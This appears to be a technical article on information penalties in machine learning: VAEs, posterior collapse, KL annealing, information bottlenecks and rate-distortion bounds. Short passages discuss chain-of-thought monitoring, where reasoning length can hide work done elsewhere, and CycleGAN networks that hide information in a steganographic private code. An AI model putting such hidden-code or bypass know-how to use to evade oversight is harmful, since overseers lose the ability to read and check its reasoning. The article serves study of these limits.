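# Why penalties on information flow collapse under training, and what this predicts for AI safety measures

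## What does it mean to limit the information in a channel, and how can a limit fail?

Machine learning systems consist of parts that pass information to one another, and each point where they do so is a channel. An image model may compress a photograph into a short list of numbers and rebuild the photograph from that list. A language model may write a chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer, and then read it back as it writes the answer. Engineers may limit what a channel carries to get a compact summary of the data, discourage memorisation, save computation, or leave a person less to read when checking the system. They commonly do this by adding a penalty on information to the loss, the number that training reduces.

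Limits on the information in a channel often fail. Training can lower the penalty by leaving the channel empty, the output can use information that arrives by another route, or two parts that are trained together can develop a code nobody else can read. Explaining these failures requires a little information theory and one model, the variational autoencoder, where the problem is easiest to see.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

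The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a digit drawn uniformly from 0 to 9 has about 3.3 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

Suppose a channel delivers a message Z about X. Some uncertainty, written H(X|Z), usually remains after the message arrives. The mutual information is the amount by which the message reduced it:

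I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = Σ p(x,z) log [p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z))]

The mutual information between X and the message Z is zero when they are independent, and it equals H(X) when Z identifies X exactly. It does not depend on which words stand for which values. If a sender and a receiver agree to swap the words "hot" and "cold", the mutual information between the weather and the message stays the same, though the message will now mislead anyone else who hears it.

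The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution, q, lies from another, p:

D_KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

KL divergence is the average extra length per message when someone uses a code designed for p but the messages come from q. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric. The divergence of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from a fair coin is 0.37 nats, while the divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is 0.51 nats. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) points out that mutual information is itself a KL divergence. It measures how far the joint distribution of two quantities is from the one they would have if they were independent.

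### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two neural networks with a channel between them. The encoder takes a datapoint x and outputs a distribution q(z|x) over a latent code z, typically a Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. The system draws one sample from this distribution, z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise. The decoder takes that sample and outputs a distribution p(x|z) over possible originals. The VAE also has a reference distribution p(z), called the prior, which is usually a standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

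Ideally training would maximise log p(x), the probability that the model gives to the real data, but computing it means summing over every possible code. Kingma and Welling maximise a lower bound instead, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

log p(x) ≥ ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − D_KL(q(z|x)‖p(z))

The first term, an average over codes drawn from the encoder, is high when the decoder reconstructs x well. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's output moves away from the prior. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) uses two terms from data compression. It calls the reconstruction loss, averaged over the data, the distortion D, and the average KL term the rate R. The ELBO is then −(D + R).

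When the encoder's output and the prior are both Gaussian, the KL term for one coordinate has a simple form:

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a KL term of ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1) ≈ 0.82 nats. A mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 give exactly zero. If the encoder outputs that second pair for every input, the decoder receives pure noise, with no information about x. Researchers working on text models reported this failure, called posterior collapse, as early as 2015. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each coordinate as a noisy communication line. The encoder can raise the line's capacity only by spreading the means further apart across datapoints or shrinking the variances, and either change raises the KL term.

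The rate can exceed the information a channel delivers. Suppose the prior is a standard normal and an encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 whatever the input. Its rate is 0.82 nats, but its mutual information is zero because the message never depends on the input. Now keep the standard deviation at 0.5 but let the means vary from input to input, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.75. The rate drops to 0.69 nats, all of which is mutual information, exactly one bit. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) gives the decomposition that explains the difference. The rate, or average KL term, is the mutual information plus the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior, so an optimiser can lower the sum by reducing either. Because the mismatch is never negative, a low rate guarantees that little information passes, but a high rate can occur even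 when none does.

Papers on these models often use the word "pressure" for the effect of training on the code. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017), for instance, refers to the "degree of applied learning pressure". The word means only that training changes a network's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss. It doesn't imply that the model intends to save bits or is aware that the loss penalises them. At a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope of the KL term is 1 with respect to the mean and −1.5 with respect to the standard deviation. A small training step on the KL term alone would therefore move the mean towards 0 and the standard deviation towards 1, though the reconstruction term may have the opposite effect.

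### Charging for information

The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues multiplies the KL term by an adjustable weight β, so that training minimises

D + βR

A β-VAE with β = 1 is an ordinary VAE. A larger β increases the penalty on each nat. The method aims to produce codes in which separate coordinates track separate features of an image, such as the width of a chair and the viewing angle, and in experiments values above 1 helped.

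Reconstructing the whole input is only one job a receiver might have. Often it needs to predict some other quantity Y, and most of X is irrelevant to that. Tishby and colleagues use speech as their example: a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, and still preserves the words. Their information bottleneck method looks for a code Z that holds little information about X and much about Y. In the form that Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, adopt, training maximises

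I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z)

From here on, β multiplies the information the channel carries about its input, so a large β means strong compression. Tishby and colleagues put β on the other term, so in their paper it has the opposite effect.

The method assumes that the code Z gets all its information about Y from X. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) explains that, under this assumption, I(Y;Z) can never exceed I(X;Z), a result known as the data processing inequality. Tightening the limit on the channel removes irrelevant detail for a while, but past some point it must remove information the receiver needs.

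An experiment on handwritten digits by Alemi, Fischer and colleagues shows both stages. Both mutual informations are hard to compute for a neural network, so they used bounds instead, an ordinary prediction loss and a KL term like the VAE's. With a small penalty (β = 0.001), their classifier misread 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without the penalty. Once β rose above roughly 0.01, errors increased sharply, and the channel held less than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one digit out of ten.

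### A price, a stated level and a physical ceiling

A penalty on each bit doesn't set how many bits will pass. With a constraint, we choose the limit directly and minimise D while keeping R at or below it. Higgins and colleagues began with a constraint, which kept a KL divergence below a level ε, and rewrote it as a penalty with weight β. This is a standard step in optimisation, and it can suggest that the two forms are interchangeable, with a suitable β for every ε.

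Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that in deep learning a constraint usually can't be replaced by an equivalent fixed penalty. The two are guaranteed to be equivalent only if the problem is convex, which roughly means it has a single bowl-shaped valley, and problems involving neural networks rarely are. Their counterexample is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is 30 degrees, where sin x is exactly 0.5. The penalty version instead minimises cos x + c·sin x for a fixed weight c. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin x is 1 and the limit is broken. If c is above 1, the minimum jumps to 0 degrees, where sin x is 0. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no value of c gives the solution at 30 degrees.

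Even where a suitable penalty weight exists, someone has to find it. Higgins and colleagues report β values of 250 for their illustrations with photographs of celebrities, 20 for rendered faces and 5 for chairs, and they state that each new dataset or architecture needs its own. Ramirez and colleagues reproduce a case in which a network had to keep half of its parameters, and finding the right weight took seven complete training runs. They also argue that a stated limit improves accountability, which matters for safety work. Anyone can check the limit, and relaxing it is visible, whereas lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning. They concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a network may meet a constraint on its training data but break it on new data. Their case for constraints is still persuasive for requirements that someone must be able to audit.

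A third kind of limit is built into the model's architecture instead of the loss. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, which replaces the encoder's output with the nearest of K stored vectors and passes on only that vector. A choice among 512 vectors carries at most 9 bits. In one experiment, three such choices represented an entire video frame, so the channel could carry at most 27 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store a single number. The reconstructions kept much of the scene, including the layout of the room, but could not be exact. If all K vectors are equally likely under the prior, the KL term is a constant, log K, so training cannot reduce it by emptying the channel. But the limit does not guarantee that the channel is used, because an encoder that picked the same vector every time would satisfy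 it and transmit nothing.

A narrow layer of real numbers is not a hard limit in this sense. One real number of unlimited precision can distinguish any number of inputs, which is why Kolchinsky and colleagues say that a continuous channel needs noise or rounding to make its information finite. Van den Oord and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. They tried a softened form of rounding that was meant to harden during training, but the decoder always inverted the softening, so no rounding took place.

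### Three kinds of failure

The clearest failure is an empty channel. Alemi, Poole and colleagues made a toy dataset in which each observation shares 0.5 nats with its hidden cause, and trained a very flexible VAE on it with the ordinary ELBO. The model reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly with a rate of only 0.0002 nats. Its decoder could model the data without the code, and when that is possible, an empty code can score as well on the ELBO as a full one. Some coordinates of a large code should stay unused, though. Demisse gives the example of the corner pixels in images of handwritten digits, which carry no information.

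The second failure is a bypass, in which the limit holds but information reaches the output by a route outside the limited channel. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) observes that chains of thought have such a route by construction, because the part of a language model that produces the answer attends to the user's prompt as well as to the written reasoning. The standard information bottleneck assumes that the code is the only path from input to answer. The paper proposes counting only the information that the reasoning adds about the answer for someone who already has the prompt, I(Y;Z|X). This corrects the objective, but the model can still use the direct route from prompt to answer. A short chain of thought may therefore mean that the model needed little reasoning or that the work happened elsewhere in the network, and the length alone is not enough to tell which.

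In the third case, the networks use the channel to carry a private code, so its contents do not mean what they appear to mean. This can happen even when information has no other route. The classic example is CycleGAN, a pair of networks trained together, one to turn aerial photographs into street maps and the other to turn the maps back into photographs. Training requires the maps to look real and the round trip to return the original picture. Those demands conflict, because a real map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the second network restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked solid grey. The first network had written the missing detail into the map as a faint, fine-grained signal.

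The limit on CycleGAN was that its maps had to look realistic. There was no penalty per bit, but such a penalty would not have ruled out a hidden code. Mutual information does not depend on which symbols carry a message, so the penalty would be the same whether the message was in plain form or in cipher. Damaging the channel did break the code. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 harmed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could, and the reconstruction also failed when Chu and colleagues merely saved the map as a compressed JPEG file.

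## Why did early text models ignore their latent code, and what did KL annealing change?

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) first described posterior collapse in detail in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, after trying to build a VAE for sentences. They started from the standard language model of the time, a recurrent neural network that predicts each word from a hidden state and updates that state after each word. This network has no single place that holds a sentence's topic, style or overall syntax, so they wanted to add a latent code that would hold them.

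"Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space" reports that an ordinary autoencoder, with no noise and no KL term, did not learn a usable latent space. Along a straight line from the code of a sentence about buying groceries to the code of one about horses, the decoder produced strings such as "horses are to buy any groceries". A VAE should do better, because the noise turns each code from a point into a region and the KL term packs the regions together, so the decoder has to produce sensible sentences from the codes in between.

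### A sentence model with an empty channel

Bowman and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM for the encoder and another for the decoder. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with gates that help it hold on to information over many steps. The encoder reads the sentence, and the decoder writes it back, predicting each word from the sampled code z and from the words before it:

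p(x|z) = Π p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

During training, the earlier words in this formula come from the real sentence, not from the decoder's own guesses. They give the decoder a source of information about the sentence besides the code, and if the code is empty, the formula reduces to a plain language model.

In nearly every training run, across most settings, the encoder's output became equal to the prior for every sentence, which made the KL term zero. Neither feeding the code to the decoder at every step nor using more elaborate encoder distributions made much difference. Earlier VAEs for images had avoided the problem because their decoders predicted each pixel independently given the code, so any dependence between pixels had to come from the code.

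The explanation that Bowman and colleagues offer begins with the first steps of training. An untrained encoder produces codes of little use, and the random draw adds noise to which an LSTM decoder is very sensitive. Local word statistics, meanwhile, are easy to learn and lower the loss quickly. So the decoder first comes to rely on the preceding words and to disregard z. That also cuts off the encoder, because its training signal from the reconstruction passes through the decoder:

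∂ log p(x|z)/∂φ = ∂ log p(x|z)/∂z · ∂z/∂φ

Here φ stands for the encoder's parameters. If the decoder's output doesn't change with z, the first factor on the right is zero, so the encoder's only gradient comes from the KL term, which moves the encoder towards the prior. Once the encoder outputs pure noise, a decoder that used z would make worse predictions. Each network therefore keeps the other where it is, which Bowman and colleagues call an "undesirable stable equilibrium".

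*Cyclical Annealing Schedule* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the same situation as two paths from the sentence to its reconstruction. One runs through the encoder and the code, and the other runs through the real preceding words. The second path is a bypass that carries so much of the sentence that the decoder can do without the code. In text models, the bypass and the empty channel are therefore parts of one failure.

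### Starting with a penalty of zero

KL annealing was the first remedy. Bowman and colleagues multiply the KL term by a weight β that changes during training:

1. Training starts with β = 0. The encoder can spread its means apart and shrink its variances at no cost, so the codes can become informative while the decoder is still taking shape.
2. β then rises gradually, in their case along an S-shaped curve. Information now has a price, and the encoder has to widen its distributions and move them towards the prior.
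3. β reaches 1 and stays there. From this point the loss is the ordinary negative ELBO.

Bowman and colleagues plotted the KL term over the first 50,000 steps on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. It rose sharply while its weight in the loss was small, fell steeply once the full penalty applied, then slowly rose again before levelling off. The late rise happened under the full penalty, which suggests that the code had begun to improve the decoder's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Early in such a schedule the loss is not a valid bound on log p(x), but they still ended up with a better bound than they got without annealing.

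### Weakening the decoder

Their other technique, word dropout, weakens the bypass. During training, it replaces a random fraction of the preceding words the decoder sees with an unknown-word token. At the extreme, it replaces all of them, so the decoder has only the code and the number of words written so far. Bowman and colleagues call this the inputless decoder.

With the standard decoder, the VAE had a test loss of 101 nats per sentence on the Penn Treebank, including a KL term of 2, while the plain language model had a loss of 100. The code reduced reconstruction loss by only 1 nat, to 99, which was less than the KL term added. With the inputless decoder, the VAE had a loss of 125, including a KL term of 15, compared with 135 for a language model with the same inputless decoder. Here the code reduced reconstruction loss by 25 nats, more than the 15 that the KL term added. At most, 2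 nats can pick out one of about seven equally likely alternatives, and 15 nats can pick out one of about three million.

The VAE's reported losses are upper bounds, while the language model's are exact, which puts the VAE at a disadvantage in these comparisons. However, the KL term of 2 nats comes from a selected model, because Bowman and colleagues searched only among settings that kept the term non-trivial. When they used neither annealing nor word dropout, the KL term was reliably zero. On the training sentences, the VAE with the standard decoder had a loss of 98, compared with 100 for the language model, so storing information in the latent code did lower the loss there, but the advantage disappeared on new text.

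Even with the inputless decoder, no model had a KL term larger than its reconstruction loss. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the encoder stores only what local statistics can't supply. This fits the results well, and means that how much information the code holds depends heavily on what else the decoder can see.

Word dropout can also worsen a model's predictions even as the latent code carries more information. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (Long, Cao and Cheung, 2019) compared several remedies on longer texts from Yahoo (79 words on average) and Yelp (96 words). On Yahoo, adding word dropout to annealing raised the KL term from 0 to 5.4 nats, but also raised the test loss from 328.6 to 330.7. On Yelp, the loss rose by about 4 nats, while the KL term reached only 1.0.

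### Why annealing often only postpones collapse

KL annealing gives ordinary training a different starting point. Once β reaches 1, the loss is the same as without annealing, so its gradients can still remove information from the latent code. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) found in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that the code typically collapsed again once ordinary training resumed.

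Annealing can prevent collapse, but the schedule has to be slow enough for the particular dataset and network, and nobody knows beforehand how slow that is. In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019), He, Spokoyny and colleagues first used a common recipe that raises β from 0.1 to 1 over ten passes through the data. Averaged over five runs, the KL term ended at 0.0 on both Yahoo and Yelp. They then tried slower schedules, starting from zero. On Yahoo, a rise over 30,000 steps still gave a KL term of 0.0, while 50,000 steps gave 0.7, 100,000 gave 4.3 and 120,000 gave 7.8. Yelp followed the same pattern with smaller numbers, reaching 2.7 at the slowest setting.

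The early peak in the KL curve is weaker evidence that the model used its code than it appears. On Yelp, He and colleagues tracked the KL term separately from the mutual information between text and code. With annealing, the KL term rose early in training, but the mutual information stayed small and the run later collapsed. The rise therefore came mostly from a mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. A low penalty allows the encoder to use the channel without ensuring that it does.

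In practice researchers tuned these schedules by hand. Bahuleyan, Mou and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation*, trained text VAEs on scene descriptions of about ten words each. A large fixed weight drove the KL term to zero, and a very small one gave something close to an ordinary autoencoder. They settled on increasing the weight until the product of the weight and the KL term peaked, while raising word dropout by 0.05 after every pass through the data until it reached 0.5. Without annealing, five random samples contained just two different sentences, one about a man playing a guitar and one about a man playing with a dog. With annealing, the samples included a band, a dancing couple and a cruise ship. But stopping at the peak can leave the weight below 1, in which case the model never trains on the ELBO.

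Annealing is still used. *GENSR* (2026), which searches for mathematical formulas that fit a dataset, raises the KL weight from 0 to 1 over the first half of training, and its KL term stabilizes above zero. But the system also trains its prior, which the paper suggests may help prevent collapse, so we can't tell from this result how much the schedule contributed.

### Repeating the schedule

A single rise in β may come too early to have a lasting effect, so Fu and colleagues repeat it. Their cyclical schedule divides training into several cycles, four by default. In a run of 40,000 steps, β climbs from 0 to 1 over the first 5,000, stays at 1 for the next 5,000, then drops back to 0 and starts again. Each drop removes the KL penalty, so information can flow through the code again. The decoder then trains with codes learned in the previous cycle, which are much more informative than the random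 ones it started with.

On the Penn Treebank, cycling both β and the learning rate gave a KL term of 2.0 nats, compared with 0.9 for a single rise in β. The reconstruction loss fell from 101.7 to 100.5, but the total loss barely changed, from 102.6 to 102.5. Fu and colleagues tested the two cycles separately and found that the benefit didn't come from the learning rate. Cycling only the learning rate gave a KL term of 0.7, while cycling only β gave 1.5. They also tried a single rise that stopped at β = 0.5. This increased the KL term to 9.6, but the total loss, calculated with the KL term at full weight, rose to 107.0.

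The effect was larger in a model of telephone conversations, where the KL term rose from 0.3 to 4.1. Given an opening remark about choosing a college, the model trained with a single rise mostly answered with versions of "i'm not sure", while the cyclical one gave more varied replies.

These gains did not carry over to longer texts. Long and colleagues report that on Yahoo, the cyclical schedule ended with a KL term of 0.0 and a loss of 328.6, the same loss as ordinary annealing. On Yelp, the KL term was 0.4, compared with 0.3 for ordinary annealing. Every cycle ends with a period at the full penalty, so the code is again exposed to the conditions that emptied it under ordinary annealing.

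### An encoder that lags behind the decoder

Schedules treat the size of the penalty as the problem. He and colleagues looked instead at the relative speed of the two networks, and they begin from another way of writing the ELBO:

ELBO = log p(x) − D_KL(q(z|x)‖p(z|x))

The new quantity, p(z|x), is the true posterior, the distribution over codes that could have produced x given the current decoder. It follows from the prior and the decoder by Bayes' rule, and the encoder's output q(z|x) approximates it. Since log p(x) does not depend on the encoder, the encoder's only task in this form is to match the true posterior, which changes whenever the decoder does.

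Junxian He and colleagues propose that text VAEs collapse because the encoder fails to keep up with the decoder early in training. The term log p(x) can favour a decoder that uses the code z, while the KL term favours a decoder whose true posterior is close to the encoder's current output. At the start of training, that output is almost the same for every input. If the decoder begins to use z and the encoder doesn't follow, the true posterior moves away from the encoder's output and the KL term grows. Training can then reduce the KL term by making the decoder independent of z again.

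They built a small synthetic dataset to watch it happen. They drew points from four Gaussian clusters in a plane and conditioned a random LSTM on each point to generate a sequence of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000. On 16,000 of these sequences they trained a VAE with a smaller LSTM and a latent code of one number, which let them compute the mean of the true posterior numerically. For 500 held-out sequences, they plotted the true posterior's mean on the horizontal axis and the encoder's mean on the vertical. If the encoder's means matched the true ones, the points would lie on the diagonal.

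All the points began at the origin. In ordinary training they first spread out sideways, which showed that the decoder had begun to use the code, but they stayed on the horizontal axis because the encoder still gave every sequence about the same mean. They then drifted back to the origin and the model collapsed. He et al. also started the encoder's means away from zero, with the same offset for every input, but the means returned to zero very quickly.

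The remedy holds the decoder fixed while training the encoder until the ELBO stops improving, usually for 30 to 100 updates, and then updates the decoder once. After each pass through the data, it estimates the mutual information on held-out examples. When the estimate stops rising, generally within five passes, ordinary training resumes. The objective is the standard ELBO throughout. On the synthetic data, the points moved to the diagonal and stayed apart.

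Raising the encoder's learning rate, which would take less computation than extra encoder updates, did not work. At up to six times the decoder's rate, the model still collapsed on Yelp, and at eight times or more the KL term exploded. Increasing the number of encoder updates per decoder step from ten to thirty raised the KL term on Yelp from 1.1 to 3.6 nats.

The table shows results on the Yahoo dataset. The rows for cyclical annealing, word dropout and max pooling come from Long and colleagues, and the others come from He and colleagues. Test cost is an estimate of −log p(x) in nats per text, so lower is better.

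| Training method | Test cost | KL term | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM language model | 328.0 | none | none |
| VAE without annealing | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VAE, annealing over ten passes | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VAE, annealing over 100,000 steps | 327.5 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| VAE, cyclical annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VAE, annealing and word dropout | 330.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| VAE, aggressive encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
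| VAE, aggressive updates and annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| VAE, max pooling and annealing | 327.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

Aggressive updates kept the channel in use without annealing, which is good evidence for the lag explanation because the loss function had not changed. On Yelp, the method gave a KL term of 3.4 and improved the loss from 358.3 to 356.9. Training took 2.2 times as long as usual on Yahoo and 3.7 times on Yelp. But slow annealing alone did slightly better than aggressive updates alone, and combining them did best. The lag may be one of several early obstacles that a slow start also helps to avoid.

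Long and colleagues offer a rival explanation. They argue that text models ignore the latent code because of how the encoder summarises the text. The encoder normally uses the LSTM's last hidden state, which depends mostly on the final words, so different texts get similar features and then nearly indistinguishable codes. When they penalised similarity between those features in a small model with three hidden units, the KL term stayed above zero. A more practical way to keep the features distinct is max pooling, in which the encoder takes each feature's largest value over the whole text. Max pooling came close to the best results with about a third as many parameter updates as aggressive training. Long and colleagues also found that aggressive training itself spreads the features apart. The two explanations may therefore describe the same change, since an encoder that keeps up with the decoder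 must give different texts different codes.

### When the reconstruction gradient vanishes first

None of this explains exactly why a nearly empty coordinate of the code becomes completely empty. Demisse's 2026 paper on λ-VAE examines the gradients in that last stretch. For each coordinate, the KL term pushes the standard deviation σ towards 1 with a force of size 1/σ − σ. Near 1 this is about 2(1 − σ), so it fades in proportion to the remaining distance. The reconstruction term usually pushes σ down, which reduces the noise. Whether the coordinate keeps carrying information depends on how fast the reconstruction force fades as σ approaches 1.

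Demisse assumes that near collapse the reconstruction gradient g shrinks at least as fast as (1 − σ)^α and considers the ratio

ρ = |g| / |1/σ − σ|

If α is greater than 1, the ratio goes to zero as σ approaches 1, so the KL term increasingly dominates and full collapse is a stable end point. If α is less than 1, the gradient fades more slowly, so the ratio grows and the coordinate resists collapse. If α equals 1, the ratio tends to a constant, which doesn't by itself determine whether the coordinate collapses.

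For example, suppose the reconstruction force is g = 2(1 − σ)^α. With α = 2 and σ = 0.9, it is 0.02 and the KL force is 0.21, a ratio of about 0.09. At σ = 0.99, the ratio falls to 0.01. With α = 0.5, the ratio rises from 3 to 10 over the same change in σ.

A feedback loop can speed up the collapse. When the codes as a whole match the prior, a coordinate with noise level σ carries roughly −ln σ nats, which is 0.69 at σ = 0.5 but only 0.11 at σ = 0.9. As the noise grows, less of the encoder's signal reaches the decoder, the reconstruction gradient weakens, and σ rises further. Bowman and colleagues described a similar process in words, but this version assumes that the codes as a whole match the prior.

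However, this condition is an assumption about the decoder. Demisse states that decoders which predict each element from the previous ones have an α far above 1, but does not derive the value from their architecture. If the decoder stayed fixed and still used z, the reconstruction gradient would be non-zero at σ = 1. The gradient vanishes only because the decoder also changes, so the exponent α describes how both networks behave during training and can't be determined from either one beforehand.

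To test the order of events, Demisse trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on points from two clusters that were stretched along one axis. The weaker coordinate's reconstruction gradient reached zero before its σ reached 1, as the argument requires. A larger test used small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and a PixelCNN decoder, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and so, like a text model's decoder, can bypass the latent code. In the standard VAE, 378 of 512 coordinates collapsed.

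The theory did not correctly predict the numerical threshold. In theory, a surviving coordinate should have a ratio of at least 1, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments a threshold of about 0.006 best separated live coordinates from dead ones. That threshold sorted them with 99.8% accuracy, so the ratio is still a useful diagnostic there.

λ-VAE counters collapse by changing the noise in the code. The decoder receives z = μ + σ^λ ε, with λ above 1, while the KL term still uses σ. Near collapse, this multiplies the reconstruction gradient by about λ. With the PixelCNN decoder, no coordinates collapsed, and a measure of the decoder's sensitivity to the code rose from 12.1 to 75.0.

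This is weaker support for the gradient argument than it looks, because the change also reduces the KL penalty on information, and either effect could explain its success. Suppose the mean is 0, σ is 0.5 and λ is 2. The real noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, for which the proper KL term is 0.92 nats, but the objective includes only 0.32. Because it understates the KL term, the objective is no longer a lower bound on log p(x), so the nearly equal scores of the two PixelCNN models (3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension) don't establish that they are equally good models of the data. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the strongest setting gave sharp reconstructions but much poorer samples from the prior than a milder one.

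*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) gives evidence from a quite different system that collapse sustains itself. It describes a network that solves abstract visual puzzles and stores the information it needs in several latent arrays. Once the KL term of an array needed for the solution fell to zero during training, the array never recovered, even when a floor held the KL term above a minimum. The paper's proposed explanation is that layers reading an array with no information have nothing to learn from, and that with the floor in place they still learned too slowly. In Bowman and colleagues' annealing curve, the KL term did rise again, but it had never fallen all the way to zero.

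### How far training dynamics can explain collapse

These accounts explain why the start of training matters so much, why an empty coordinate tends to stay empty, and how a different order of updates can change the outcome even when the loss is the same. According to all of them, training gets stuck in collapse even though a better solution exists.

The figures from He and colleagues leave some doubt that ordinary training missed a better solution. At least on Yahoo, there may have been none as measured by the ELBO, which is what training optimizes. The test losses in the table come from a different estimate, which averages over many codes and is closer to log p(x). Measured by the ELBO, their best model on Yahoo had a loss of 328.4 nats, and their plain language model had a loss of 328.0. The two can be compared because a VAE that ignores its code is just a language model with a KL term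 of zero. On Yelp, the VAE that used its code had a lower loss than the language model, 357.2 nats against 358.1. The gaps of 0.4 and 0.9 nats are not much larger than the standard deviation between runs of the language model, which was 0.3 on Yahoo and 0.6 on Yelp.

If the loss is lowest when the latent code carries no information, training the encoder faster or annealing the KL penalty can at most steer training to another stable solution. Lucas and colleagues show that the code can collapse even when the encoder matches the true posterior exactly rather than lagging behind it. For the simplest VAEs, which use linear networks, *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) proves that above a certain KL weight β, the code collapses however long training continues. Well-tuned annealing makes the model converge sooner but does not change that threshold.

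## When is an empty channel the best solution to the training objective?

The text experiments did not show whether training had missed a better solution or had already found the best one. That depends on which solutions have the highest ELBO when optimisation works perfectly. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi et al.) answers this using only the rate R (the average KL term) and the distortion D (the average reconstruction loss).

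### Bounding the information from both sides

Let H be the entropy of the data, which is the same whatever the model. The mutual information between the data and the code lies between two limits:

H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R

The upper limit follows from the earlier decomposition of the rate into mutual information and a non-negative mismatch with the prior.

For the lower limit, start from I(X;Z) = H − H(X|Z). The term H(X|Z) is the loss of an ideal decoder, one that knows exactly how often each input lies behind each code. Call the ideal decoder's distribution q(x|z). A real decoder p(x|z) can at best equal it, and any difference adds to the loss:

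D = H(X|Z) + E[D_KL(q(x|z)‖p(x|z))]

So D is at least H(X|Z), and H − D is at most the mutual information.

Adding the expressions for D and R gives the total that ELBO training minimises:

D + R = H + decoder mismatch + prior mismatch

The mutual information has cancelled out, because each nat of it raises the rate by one nat and lowers the distortion by one nat.

Suppose the data are digits drawn uniformly from 0 to 9, with an entropy of 2.30 nats. A code that records only whether the digit is odd or even has a rate of 0.69 nats. Five equally likely digits remain, so the distortion is 1.61 nats and the total is 2.30. The total is also 2.30 for an empty code, which has a rate of 0 and a distortion of 2.30, and for a code that identifies the digit, which has a rate of 2.30 and a distortion of 0. The total rises only if part of the model performs poorly. For example, if the decoder does not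 use the odd-or-even code, the distortion returns to 2.30 while the rate stays at 0.69, for a total of 2.99.

### From autoencoding to autodecoding

Alemi and colleagues plot rate on the horizontal axis and distortion on the vertical axis. In the bottom right corner, where the rate is H and the distortion is zero, the code identifies every input exactly, and the decoder only has to map the code back to the input. They call this corner the autoencoding limit.

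A diagonal line runs up and to the left from that corner. The code holds less information further along the line, and the decoder has to assign probabilities to the details the code leaves out. The line ends in the top left corner, the autodecoding limit, where the rate is zero and the distortion is H. The code is empty at this limit, and the decoder models the whole data distribution by itself.

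No model can fall below the line. A poor prior raises the rate, which moves a model to the right of the line, and a poor decoder raises the distortion, which moves a model above it.

If the networks are unrestricted, any encoder can reach the line as long as the decoder equals q(x|z) and the prior equals the overall distribution of codes. An encoder that outputs pure noise can therefore have the same ELBO, −H, as one that copies its input. The average log-likelihood log p(x) is also −H everywhere on the line, so a good score on either measure is not evidence that the channel carries any information.

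The tie requires networks of unlimited capacity and a penalty weight of exactly 1, so that adding a nat of rate offsets removing a nat of distortion. Real networks trace out a curve above the line, and the ELBO is highest where the curve's slope is −1. Where that point lies depends on the relative strengths of the encoder, decoder and prior.

### How close the ties are in practice

In the toy experiment described earlier, ELBO training gave a rate of only 0.0002 nats, although each observation shares 0.5 nats with its hidden cause. That cause is a binary variable that takes one of its values 70% of the time. Alemi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to it and sorted the result into one of 30 bins. They also trained the same model to minimise

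D + |R − 0.5|

and the rate came out at 0.4999 nats. This version also reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, and its codes formed two clusters with about 70% and 30% of the probability, matching the hidden variable. The target of 0.5 came from knowing how the data were made, which is not possible with real data, though Alemi and colleagues think a reasonable target is usually easy to guess.

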